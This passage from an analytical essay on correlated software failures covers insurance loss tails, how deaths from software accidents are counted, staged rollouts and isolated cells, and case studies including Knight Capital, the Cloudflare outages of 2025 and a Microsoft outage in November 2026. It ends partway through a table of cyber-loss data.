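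*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats the risk from a fleet's shared AI model as a floor under expected shortfall. In the example with β = 0.1, the floor is about 11% of everything insured. Dividing a fleet into compartments can stop failures spreading between agents, but in their analysis the floor falls only if someone prevents the shared fault or fewer agents depend on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee emphasise that their numbers are illustrative, so the floor for any real fleet is unknown.

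Averaging can fail even when losses are independent, if their sizes have a tail exponent below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model of a firm's yearly cyber losses, which adds up a random number of losses and treats their number and sizes as independent. When the exponent a is below 1, the total of n losses typically grows as n^(1/a). With a = 0.7, a hundred times as many losses produce about 700 times the total, so the typical cost per loss rises with the number of losses.

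An insurer can solve this second problem by limiting what each policy pays. A limit doesn't solve the first problem, because many customers can still claim together. Insurers can exclude widespread events from their policies, but many customers worry most about those events.

Henderson and colleagues report that cyber insurers pass an unusually large share of their risk to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), and attribute this to insurers being uncomfortable holding it themselves. A property insurer can spread its risk by selling policies across the country, because a hurricane in southern Florida does little harm in California. But a cyber insurer's customers in both states may run the same software, so one fault could affect them all. Henderson and colleagues think the fear is overdone, partly because insurers have coped with two natural disasters costing over $200 billion each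 in the last 20 years. That is a reasonable argument that the industry could afford a large loss, but losses would still be hard to average across customers, and insurers would still have to keep money available for a very large loss that may never happen.

### Assumptions that real failures break

A shared fault rarely disables every copy. The CrowdStrike file missed machines that were switched off, and only two of the 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Suppose a fault occurs one year in ten and disables each of the 100 units with a probability of 10%. The expected loss is still one unit a year. The chance of losing ten or more in a year is about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 100 for the all-or-none fault, but losing even 30 is almost impossible. For the same expected loss, assuming all-or-none failure therefore exaggerates the chance of losing the whole fleet and can understate the chance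 of losing a substantial part of it.

Engineers can drop this assumption by using the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often one, two, three or more components fail together. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers both this model and the beta-factor model. The alpha-factor model suits a plant with four pumps because it needs only four numbers. A fleet of a million computers would need a million numbers, and nobody has the data to estimate them, so an analyst has to assume a probability distribution for the share of computers that fail together.

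Harm per failure isn't fixed either, and can rise or fall as failures increase. It rises when replacements run out or repair crews can't keep up. If harm per failure grows as the number of failures to the power 0.3, total harm grows as that number to the power 1.3, and a footprint exponent of 1 becomes a loss exponent of about 0.77. In that case correlation does change the exponent, because each failure does more harm when many happen together.

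However, people react to a large failure while it is still going on, which may limit the worst case. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the 2017 NotPetya attack, when companies that had heard about the first victims switched off their computers before the malware reached them. This helps only if the warning arrives before the fault does. Henderson and colleagues also cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger. Both effects would make the largest losses smaller than a straight power law predicts.

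## Why software accidents kill few people and cost much money

The harm from each failure depends mostly on what the software controls. A failure on one computer usually kills no one, so repeating it on many computers still kills no one. But almost every failure costs somebody money. If each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage had kept one worker idle for an eight-hour day at $50 an hour, the lost wages alone would have been $3.4 billion.

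### What makes a failure deadly

A software failure can kill if the software controls something dangerous, such as a radiation beam, a drug dose or a moving vehicle, or if it protects people from another danger. Someone also has to be close enough to be harmed, and nobody was on board the Ariane 5 rocket when it broke up.

Even then, a barrier that doesn't depend on the failed software may prevent the harm. Two similar faults had very different results for this reason. On 14 September 2004, the system that controllers in Palmdale, California, used to talk to aircraft shut down when a countdown timer reached zero. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the FAA was already distributing a patch for the bug. In the meantime, it had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they hadn't done so. The backup failed within a minute. Aircraft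 came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a crash.

In February 1991, a US Patriot missile-defence battery in Saudi Arabia also failed because its computer had run too long without a restart, which made its tracking less precise. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that specialists had written a patch for the problem but gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of all US service members who died in the war. Nothing else stopped the Scud, whereas the aircraft over California had a second line of defence.

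Many systems can also protect people by stopping. Jackson writes in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that a radiotherapy machine can be dependable even if it is sometimes out of service, but it must never give an overdose. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and an action that is safe in the air may be dangerous on the ground. The software on an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, to prevent pilots from using it in flight. The wheels slid on the wet runway without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end.

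A safe state helps only if the system can detect when to enter it. The Therac-25 could have switched off its beam at any time, but it didn't detect that it was giving an overdose. Software that crashes is often less dangerous than software that keeps running and does the wrong thing.

Stopping safely can be very expensive. The 2026 US flight stop and the grounding of the 737 MAX were costly because regulators chose to keep aircraft on the ground. Some of the largest financial losses in the record therefore came from preventing deaths.

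### Counting the deaths

The US road safety agency records every fatal road accident, but Jackson notes that no government agency has the job of recording deaths caused by software. Researchers have to rely on investigations and news reports, and the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) warns that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest.

The best-known count is *Computer-related accidental death*, a 1994 article by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. It groups the deaths by whether they arose from physical causes, software errors or the interaction between people and computers. According to a Korean-language outline by the blogger yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie regarded his data as inadequate and concluded that fatal accidents rarely result from a design fault alone.

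The computer scientist Tony Hoare summarised MacKenzie's results in a 1996 paper that Regehr quotes on his blog. Hoare wrote that "several thousand" deaths had been reliably attributed to dependence on computers, but only about ten to software errors, most of them radiotherapy overdoses. These figures are second-hand and may be wrong. The ten can't include Dhahran, for example, where investigators blamed a software error for the failure to stop a missile that killed 28 people. Even with those deaths added, software errors would account for only a few per cent of the total.

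Regehr wrote in 2012 that, as far as he knew, the number of deaths reliably attributed to software was still not hugely larger than ten. One of his readers replied that mishaps with medical scanners alone must kill more than 100 people a year. Neither had data to settle the matter.

The number of deaths attributed to software depends on how large a part it must play before a death counts. The six most recent accidents on a list by Baseline, from 1995 to 2003, killed 397 people, 384 of them in two airliner crashes. Software was only one cause of each crash. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, and a jury held the maker of its flight-management system 17% responsible. Counting deaths in proportion to that blame would attribute 27 of them to software instead of 159. The other crash happened in Guam in 1997, when a Korean airliner flew too low.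 A correctly configured warning system would almost certainly have prevented it.

The sources disagree on how many people died. Baseline gives 225 deaths for Guam, while the National Research Council gives 200. The Council says that the Therac-25 killed more than five people, but the detailed investigation supports only about three.

Ding's military cases show how a narrow definition of software failure can keep software from being counted as a cause of an accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, and in its report it treated the navigation software as having worked flawlessly because it had met its technical requirements. Later investigations pointed to problems with the software. Ding argues that software can meet every requirement and still fail the people who use it, and he applies this to the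 USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His broader definition seems right for estimating harm, since a confusing display can kill people just as a programming error can. But it also makes it harder to say how many of the deaths better software would have prevented.

The National Research Council describes a clearer example from Afghanistan. A US soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite navigation device, saw a low-battery warning and changed the battery. The device then reset the target to its own location, as it was designed to do after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. A count of software errors might omit these deaths because the program worked as specified.

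More recent counts of AI accidents have similar problems. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents and found more than 50 involving robots. Well over 30 of these were accidents with autonomous vehicles, and in many of them it was unclear whether the automated driving feature was on. Many of the other robots did not use AI. These are counts of incidents, not deaths, and the databases are incomplete.

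### How an outage becomes a bill

An outage costs a company the sales it can't make, the wages of staff who can't work and the price of repairs. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion in lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Cyber Daily reports that Parametrix based its work on real-time monitoring of more than 6,000 technology businesses. The total is therefore a modelled estimate, not a sum of losses from company accounts. Parametrix is also an insurer, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

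About one in four Fortune 500 companies had a disruption, according to Axios, and those companies lost an average of $44 million. Averaged across the whole Fortune 500, the loss was about $11 million per company. Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion. Each airline lost far more than the average healthcare company, but there were few airlines.

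Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policy limits were low compared with the possible damage. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube also expected the vast majority of the damage to be uninsured. Insurance payments are therefore a poor measure of severity, although they are often the first figures available.

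The first estimates for the Microsoft outage of November 2026 were all of insured losses. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* reports estimates from two modelling firms, a lower one from CyberCube and a higher one from Kovrr. The table compares these with estimates for two earlier outages, including Ali's for the Amazon outage, in *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, and CyberCube's range for the CrowdStrike outage, which CIO Dive reported.

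| Outage | Estimate by | Insured loss | Coverage of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 without Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Cyber insurance market |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Moody's | $22 million on average, with a 95% chance of no more than $76 million | US cyber insurance |
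| Microsoft, November 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300 million to $500 million | Insurers' losses from the global outage |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | CyberCube | Under $100 million, or $350 million at most | Worldwide |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Kovrr | Up to $700 million | Total insured loss |

Kovrr's upper figure for the Microsoft outage is seven times CyberCube's main figure. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re agreed with CyberCube that the outage would have a minimal effect on insurers.

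Policy terms partly explain why a large outage can lead to a small insurance bill. Some policies cover only malicious attacks. Others start paying only after a waiting period, which Marsh Re put at four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones. If the policy excluded losses during the wait, a company with a 12-hour waiting period could claim for only the last 2.5 hours of Amazon's 14.5-hour disruption. The law firm Bracewell's *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026) adds that insurers designed cyber policies around hackers, property policies around fire and wind, and liability policies around injuries to other people, so a supplier's technical fault fits none of them well.

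Much of the disruption in November 2026 was also just delay, and delayed work isn't necessarily lost. A trial in Manchester paused, financial firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax, and companies rescheduled their earnings announcements, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. A shop that sells through promotional emails may have lost some sales for good, but it lost little if a customer ordered a day later. To collect insurance, a company has to prove lost earnings or extra costs.

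If insurers paid the same share as Parametrix expected for CrowdStrike, CyberCube's $100 million would imply a total loss of between $500 million and $1 billion. But the share could easily be different, because CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own computers, while Microsoft's mostly had to wait or find another way to communicate.

### Deaths that nobody counts

An explosion or air crash kills people in one place, and investigators look for the cause. An outage that delays treatment might kill one patient in each of 30 hospitals, and each death could look like the result of the patient's illness.

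Deaths caused by hospital computer outages are hard to find. Suppose the affected hospitals normally have 1,000 deaths on a given day. That number would usually vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060, so 30 extra deaths would not stand out, though several hundred would. At one death for every million computers that crashed, the CrowdStrike outage would have killed eight or nine people, far too few to see in national statistics. A researcher would have to examine individual cases and judge whether each patient would have survived with working computers.

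Records of interrupted services don't show whether an outage harmed patients. During the Microsoft outage, Britain's National Health Service lost email and Teams for much of the day, and pharmacies processed prescriptions late. These reports establish that care was harder to deliver, but not that anyone died. Parametrix's figure for healthcare doesn't measure harm to patients either, because a hospital can lose millions of dollars without harming a patient, or harm one and lose almost no money.

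Hospitals often cope when software fails. The National Research Council describes a software failure at a Chicago-area hospital that made every medication record inaccessible for almost a day. Staff collected paper records from the nurses' stations and typed them in again, and no patient was injured. The hospital kept the paper for ordinary record-keeping, but it also served as a barrier independent of the software. A hospital that has since stopped using paper might not cope as well.

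People can improvise less when emergency calls fail, because a person whose heart has stopped can't wait for a network to recover. The National Research Council cites the collapse of London's ambulance dispatch system as evidence that losing a service can be dangerous even when the software controls no hazardous machine. To attribute a death to such a failure, an investigator would need to know when the patient called, how long help was delayed and whether faster treatment would have worked. Baseline attributes three deaths to the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada, to which a software failure contributed. The count may be so low for an event of that size either because people coped well or because nobody traced most of the deaths.

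According to HeadTopics, a news aggregator, chlorine gas hurt 15 hotel guests in Germany during the Microsoft outage after a pool safety system that sent its warnings by email went silent. The report needs confirmation. Even if it is accurate, the outage didn't release the gas, and a warning would have helped only if someone had read it and acted in time. But if the system had also sounded an alarm beside the pool, the guests wouldn't have depended on email.

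Software faults in medical equipment could cause many more uncounted deaths than outages do. The FDA's database contains almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005, and software caused 7.7% of device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Multiplying these figures gives an unreliable estimate of about 2,300 deaths from software, because a recall may involve no deaths and a fault that kills many people counts as only one recall. Hospitals also report few of their device failures.

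A Gresham College lecture on computer bugs in healthcare (2018) cites an estimate that preventable errors and accidents of all kinds contribute to 440,000 deaths a year in US hospitals. If software played a part in one in 1,000 of those, it would contribute to 440 deaths a year, more than the two 737 MAX crashes together. The one in 1,000 is invented, and the 440,000 may be much too high, but the calculation shows that scattered deaths involving software could easily outnumber those in the famous accidents.

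The total number of deaths from software is therefore probably much higher than the totals in the lists. The largest death toll listed for a single failure is less likely to be badly wrong, because hundreds of sudden deaths with a common cause are hard to miss. An outage might have killed dozens of people without anyone noticing, but probably not thousands. The largest death toll matters more than the total for estimating how severe the rare, worst accidents could be.

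### When the pattern would break

The low death toll depends on the kinds of machine that have shared software so far. A single fault could kill many people at once if the same software controlled many dangerous machines and the same trigger reached them together. Some medical implants already come close to meeting these conditions. The National Research Council reports that software problems led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators between 1990 and 2000. If a faulty update reached that many patients and killed one in 1,000, 200 people would die, with little chance to learn from the first death.

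The Council expected the worst software catastrophes to involve hazardous materials. At the time, a chemical release at any one of 123 US plants could have exposed more than a million people. However, software had not been implicated in any disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl.

Physical barriers that are independent of the software could keep even a simultaneous failure from becoming a mass disaster. Suppose a bad update makes the control software at 1,000 plants raise the pressure in a tank too far. If each tank has a mechanical relief valve that fails independently one time in 1,000, the expected result is one release, which is something like an ordinary plant accident. There could be 1,000 releases if the same faulty software also operates the valves.

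Whether engineers keep barriers such as interlocks depends partly on how much they trust software. MacKenzie argued that this trust can make computers more dangerous, and that wariness can make them safer. AECL left the older machine's interlocks off the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to replace them. If the low death toll from past software accidents persuades other manufacturers to leave out such barriers, it will become a worse guide to future accidents.

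## Staged rollouts, limits on spread and recovery

Relief valves and interlocks limit the harm after a program has failed. Companies with large fleets also try to keep a fault from reaching every copy and to restore failed copies quickly.

Engineers first test a change on machines that serve no customers. They then begin a staged rollout, watching each group of machines for crashes, error messages or slow responses before moving on to a larger group. If problems appear, an automatic system should halt the release and roll it back by reinstalling the previous version on the machines that have the new one. Restoring normal service comes last and can take much longer if machines need repair by hand or delayed work has piled up.

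Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a typical staged rollout. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks on them. New versions of its software first handle traffic from its own employees, then from a growing percentage of customers, starting with non-paying ones. Each team decides beforehand which measurements count as failure and how to respond. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the old version.

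### What a first stage of 1% achieves

Suppose a supplier has an update with a fault that will disable every machine that gets it. Sent to a million machines at once, it disables a million. Now suppose the supplier starts with 1% of them, and there is a 90% chance that the fault shows there in time to stop the release. The expected number of disabled machines is

0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 109,000

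The chance of losing the whole fleet falls from certainty to one in ten, but the worst case is still the loss of a million machines. Of the 109,000 machines expected to be lost, 100,000 come from the one case in ten where the fault doesn't appear in the first stage, so making that stage smaller would reduce the expected loss only slightly.

A second stage might save more, depending on why the first one missed the fault. The second stage in the table brings the total to 10% of machines.

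| Release | Expected machines disabled | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000,000 | Certain |
| 1%, then everyone | 109,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1%, 10%, then everyone; each stage has its own 90% chance of showing the fault | 28,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1%, 10%, then everyone; any fault that the first stage misses is dormant | 109,000 | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the stages' chances of missing a fault assumes that each stage misses faults independently of the others. Engineers make the same assumption when they multiply the failure probabilities of two separately written programs, and it is often wrong for the same reason.

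A first stage of 10,000 machines is good at revealing frequent faults. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000 each day, about ten crash on the first day. If it crashes one in 100,000, the chance of even one crash that day is only about 10%, and an engineer would probably blame the machine. But a fault that rare would crash only about ten machines a day in the whole fleet. The dangerous faults do nothing during the rollout and then appear everywhere, because their trigger is a date, a heavy load or a setting nobody has switched on yet.

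Staging also makes large losses rarer without necessarily changing the tail exponent. Take the earlier example in which the chance that a product has more than n copies is 1,000/n, and a fault disables every copy. If every supplier uses the 1% stage above, the chance that a fault disables more than n machines becomes

0.1 × 1,000/n + 0.9 × 10/n = 109/n

The second term covers faults caught in the first stage. Such a fault disables more than n machines only if the product has more than 100n copies. Large failures are now about nine times rarer, but the exponent is still 1. As before, the exponent would rise only if suppliers of popular products caught a larger share of their faults than other suppliers did.

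### Separate cells

Another control is to divide a fleet into cells, groups of machines that have their own copies of the services they need and can't pass work or faulty messages to one another. If an overload starts in one of ten equal cells, the other nine keep working. Isolation therefore lowers the worst case for cascades, which staging doesn't do. The drawback is that each cell needs its own spare servers, because it can't use another cell's when it runs short.

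To get the full benefit of cells, a company has to release changes to one cell at a time, because cells don't help if a supplier sends the same bad file to all of them at once. The cells also have to be separate in practice. Microsoft had partitions between its email gateways in November 2026, but the partitions failed along with the servers.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital lost more than $460 million even though it released its new code in stages. Knight wrote the code so that its order router could take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The router received a customer's order and sent smaller orders to trading venues until it had filled the whole amount.

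The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to switch on the new code. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but it became dangerous in 2005, when Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

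Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few of its eight servers at a time, over successive days. A technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its count no longer worked. By the time Knight stopped the router 45 minutes later, the 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in other stocks that it didn't own.

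Staging didn't help because it staggered only the copying of the code. The code wasn't used until the programme opened, and the opening affected all eight servers on the same morning. Before then there was presumably little to see. Even careful monitoring of the new code would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was on the one server that didn't have it.

Rolling back made the problem worse. While the router was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version is safe under current conditions, and the reused flag had made it unsafe.

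Knight's staff had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring program relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

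An automatic limit would have stopped the router even though nobody understood the fault. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the router would have passed the account's limit within a second or so. Even a cut-off at $200 million would have stopped it after about 80 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million.

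Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also had a recent warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't ask whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses of 1 August. It fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that required such controls.

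### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent configuration changes to most of its servers within seconds. Two such changes caused outages less than three weeks apart.

The first involved a machine-learning model that detects website requests made by bots, using a file that lists the traits to check. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query produced a new file every five minutes, and an automatic system sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. On 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicates. The file grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that the software could load. Much of the software that handled traffic to customers' websites then failed, and visitors saw error pages.

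Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the database change gradually. This gave no protection, because even a partly updated database could produce a bad file for the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was bad only if the query that produced it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also happened to go down. They settled on the file as the cause about two hours after the first automatic detection.

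Cloudflare restored an earlier file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and all services were working by 17:06. In the meantime, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another of its services that had failed. Once the main fault was gone, a backlog of login attempts slowed the page again.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the second outage began on 5 December, while engineers were releasing protection in stages against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the protection. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they switched it off everywhere at once. This triggered a programming error that had been in the code for many years, and the outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

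The change reached the whole network within about a minute, and automatic alerts led the engineers to declare an incident two minutes later. The outage lasted 25 minutes. Monitoring this good can stop a staged release early, but once a change is everywhere, it can only shorten the outage.

After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches, which turn off a misbehaving feature across the network. Seventeen days later, a kill switch triggered the December outage. Engineers had used the kill switch system before, but never on that type of rule. An emergency stop is also a change that reaches every machine, and people have less practice with it than with ordinary changes.

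Some variety in the software limited both failures. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of the program that handles their traffic. In November the new version returned errors. The old one stayed up but gave every request the same bot score, which led some customers to block real visitors. In December only the old version failed, and Cloudflare's separate network in China kept working.

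Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. A program that can't read a new file should keep using the last good one or let traffic through without the check. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad change should first affect a small share of non-paying customers. For recovery, it set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026.

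These measures would very probably have kept both outages small, because both faults appeared within minutes. But Cloudflare is judging its own work, and a dormant fault could still get through.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did, so software companies are under pressure to release more fixes in less time. Microsoft's monthly batch of fixes set a record in June 2026 with nearly 200 (Krebs on Security, *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026*, 2026). The September batch had 974 (Arghire, *Microsoft Patches Record 974 Vulnerabilities, Including Two Exploited Zero-Days*, 2026). October's had about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier (Entrepreneur, *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*).

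More fixes mean more chances of a mistake. If one fix in 1,000 had a serious fault, 170 fixes a month would produce one about every six months, and 1,400 a month about every three weeks. Rushed testing would presumably also raise the fault rate. *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the September batch caused problems with remote connections, virtual machines and USB audio, and that Microsoft had to release an emergency repair.

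Several officials and security experts blamed hurried patching for part of the wave of outages in November 2026. In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), one security executive said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee there was no indication the outages were related. But according to Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, he attributed one of them, at the National Security Agency, to patches for PHP, a programming language many websites use.

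The two largest outages fit this explanation badly. Microsoft's email defect was already months old, and the company hasn't said whether the fix that contained it had anything to do with security. The FAA's trouble began when a copper line was replaced. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, either of which might or might not have involved a security patch. The link to patching is reasonably well supported for the NSA and mostly conjecture for the others.

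Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has warned of months of disruption as companies rush to fix security flaws exposed by AI, sometimes with less time to test the fixes (IANS, *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft*, 2026). Smith is well placed to know, but Microsoft also benefits if people see outages as an industry-wide problem.

Delaying security patches has dangers too. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues ‘Code Red’ After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses* cites research by Google's security division Mandiant on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. In 2018 and 2019 they took an average of 63 days after its disclosure. By 2025 they were exploiting flaws an average of about a week before a patch was available. Even a patch that reaches every machine at once is then too late for some victims, and each day of staging leaves the remaining machines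 open to attacks already under way.

Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* describes how Microsoft wants to respond to the outage. Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 services, complained in a memo that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every server. For the most urgent security problems, he wanted to get "from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour", and admitted that Microsoft was not there yet. That hour would have to include writing and testing the patch as well as sending it out.

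An example with invented numbers shows the attraction. Suppose a fleet has a million machines, one fix in 1,000 disables every machine that gets it, and attackers break into one in 10,000 unpatched machines each day. The staged releases use the 1% stage described earlier. The average machine waits three days for the fix in the slow release and half an hour in the fast one.

| Release of one security fix | Expected machines disabled by the fix | Expected break-ins during the wait |
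|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000 | 0 |
| Staged over six days | 109 | 300 |
| Staged over one hour | 109 | 2 |

Staging the fix over six days leaves 891 fewer machines disabled than releasing it all at once, but allows 300 more break-ins. This is worthwhile only if a break-in is less than about three times as harmful as a disabled machine. The one-hour release looks better than either in the table, but only because its first stage is assumed to be just as likely to reveal a fault. A one-hour release would miss a fault that takes between an hour and six days to appear, such as one that occurs only at the daily peak in traffic.

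Famous outages give little reason to prefer a six-day rollout to a one-hour one. The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare showed within minutes, so either schedule would probably have caught them, and neither would have caught Microsoft's email defect. But this evidence is biased, because a fault that a company catches on the third day of a rollout never becomes a famous outage.

The table also covers only scattered break-ins. Arghire reports that 20 of the flaws Microsoft fixed in September were potentially wormable, meaning a malicious program might use them to spread between machines by itself. Delaying fixes therefore also carries a small risk of losing much of the fleet at once.

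Companies can at least keep the fastest releases for the flaws that most need them. The Business Times cites a count of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. Engineers could release nearly all the other fixes slowly with little added risk if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use. They can't predict this reliably, but a rough ranking would still reduce the number of emergency releases.

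Another compromise is to block attacks on a flaw from outside the vulnerable program while engineers test the real fix. Microsoft's *The patch window is closing* (2026) advertises a product for this, which it calls virtual patching, and ChannelNews reports that Cisco and OpenAI have released a free tool with a similar purpose. This temporary protection gives engineers time to release the fix in stages, but it has to reach customers quickly, so it can spread a new fault. Cloudflare caused the December outage while deploying this kind of protection for React.

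## What the records contain and what loss curves fitted to them show

Controls such as staged releases make large software failures rarer but don't prevent all of them. Estimating how large the remaining failures could be requires records of past losses, and all of these records are incomplete. If a database contains a random half of all large losses, they look half as frequent as they are, but the tail exponent stays the same. The exponent changes only if a loss's chance of being recorded depends on its size.

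If the true exponent is 1.2, the mean loss is finite. But if a loss ten times as large is also twice as likely to be recorded, the recorded losses have an exponent of about 0.9, which implies an infinite mean. (If the true exponent is a and the chance of being recorded grows as the loss to the power b, the recorded exponent is a − b. Doubling with each tenfold increase makes b about 0.3.) An analyst can avoid this distortion by fitting the curve only to losses above the size at which the record becomes complete, but for most records nobody knows that size.

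### What gets into each record

The FDA keeps adverse-event reports, which describe harm to patients from medical devices, and recalls, which describe faults in the devices. The six Therac-25 overdoses would be six adverse-event reports and one recall. A recall shows which devices share a fault but not how many patients it hurt. Each adverse-event report covers the harm to one patient, usually without showing whether other devices have the same fault. Hospitals have reported few of their device failures, so a fault that harms many patients in different places may appear as a handful of unconnected reports. The largest harm from a single fault then looks smaller than it was, which makes the tail of the loss curve look too thin.

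Aviation has the most complete record of deaths, because governments investigate practically every fatal airliner crash. But an airliner carries a few hundred people, so the tail of deaths per crash ends at about that number, however badly the software fails. The cause of an accident is harder to establish than the death toll. When investigators blame the operators, as the US Navy first did after the USS *John S. McCain* collision, the accident may be left out of a list of software failures. Small accidents are probably left out more often, because investigators spend longer on large ones and are more likely to find that software contributed. If so, the tail of software accidents looks heavier than it is.

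Records of harm also leave out near misses, such as the blown fuses at the University of Chicago that had the same cause as the deaths in Texas. A forecaster who could count near misses would know much more about how often a dangerous fault is triggered, although the exponent fitted to the losses that did occur would stay the same.

Lists compiled from the news, like Baseline's list of deadly accidents or MacKenzie's count of computer-related deaths, contain only failures that journalists thought worth reporting. They include nearly all large failures but miss most small ones, which makes the tail of the loss distribution look heavier than it is.

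Exposure has also changed since the older records were made. Only 11 hospitals had a Therac-25, and no record from the 1980s could contain a failure of 8.5 million computers. Pooling old and new events may therefore give a thinner tail than the one that applies today. This doesn't always happen. In the data on stolen identities that Maillart and Sornette studied, the number of thefts rose very fast until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportions of large and small thefts stayed about the same.

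Researchers often get data on financial losses from commercial databases, such as the one run by the US firm Advisen, which collects reports of cyber losses from news media, government sources, breach-notification sites and other vendors. The Advisen data that Malavasi and colleagues analysed in 2021 covered 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020. Only 3,792, about 3%, had both a loss figure and the company details that the analysis needed. Companies keep quiet about losses to protect their reputations, but a large loss is harder to hide because it may lead to a lawsuit or a fine. The 3% therefore probably contains too many large losses, which would again make the tail look too heavy.

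Very few of the 3,792 losses are software accidents. Most are privacy violations, break-ins, thefts and frauds. The two closest categories, configuration errors and processing errors, together have 96 entries (2.5%), and these include hardware faults and user mistakes.

| Category in the Advisen data | Losses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
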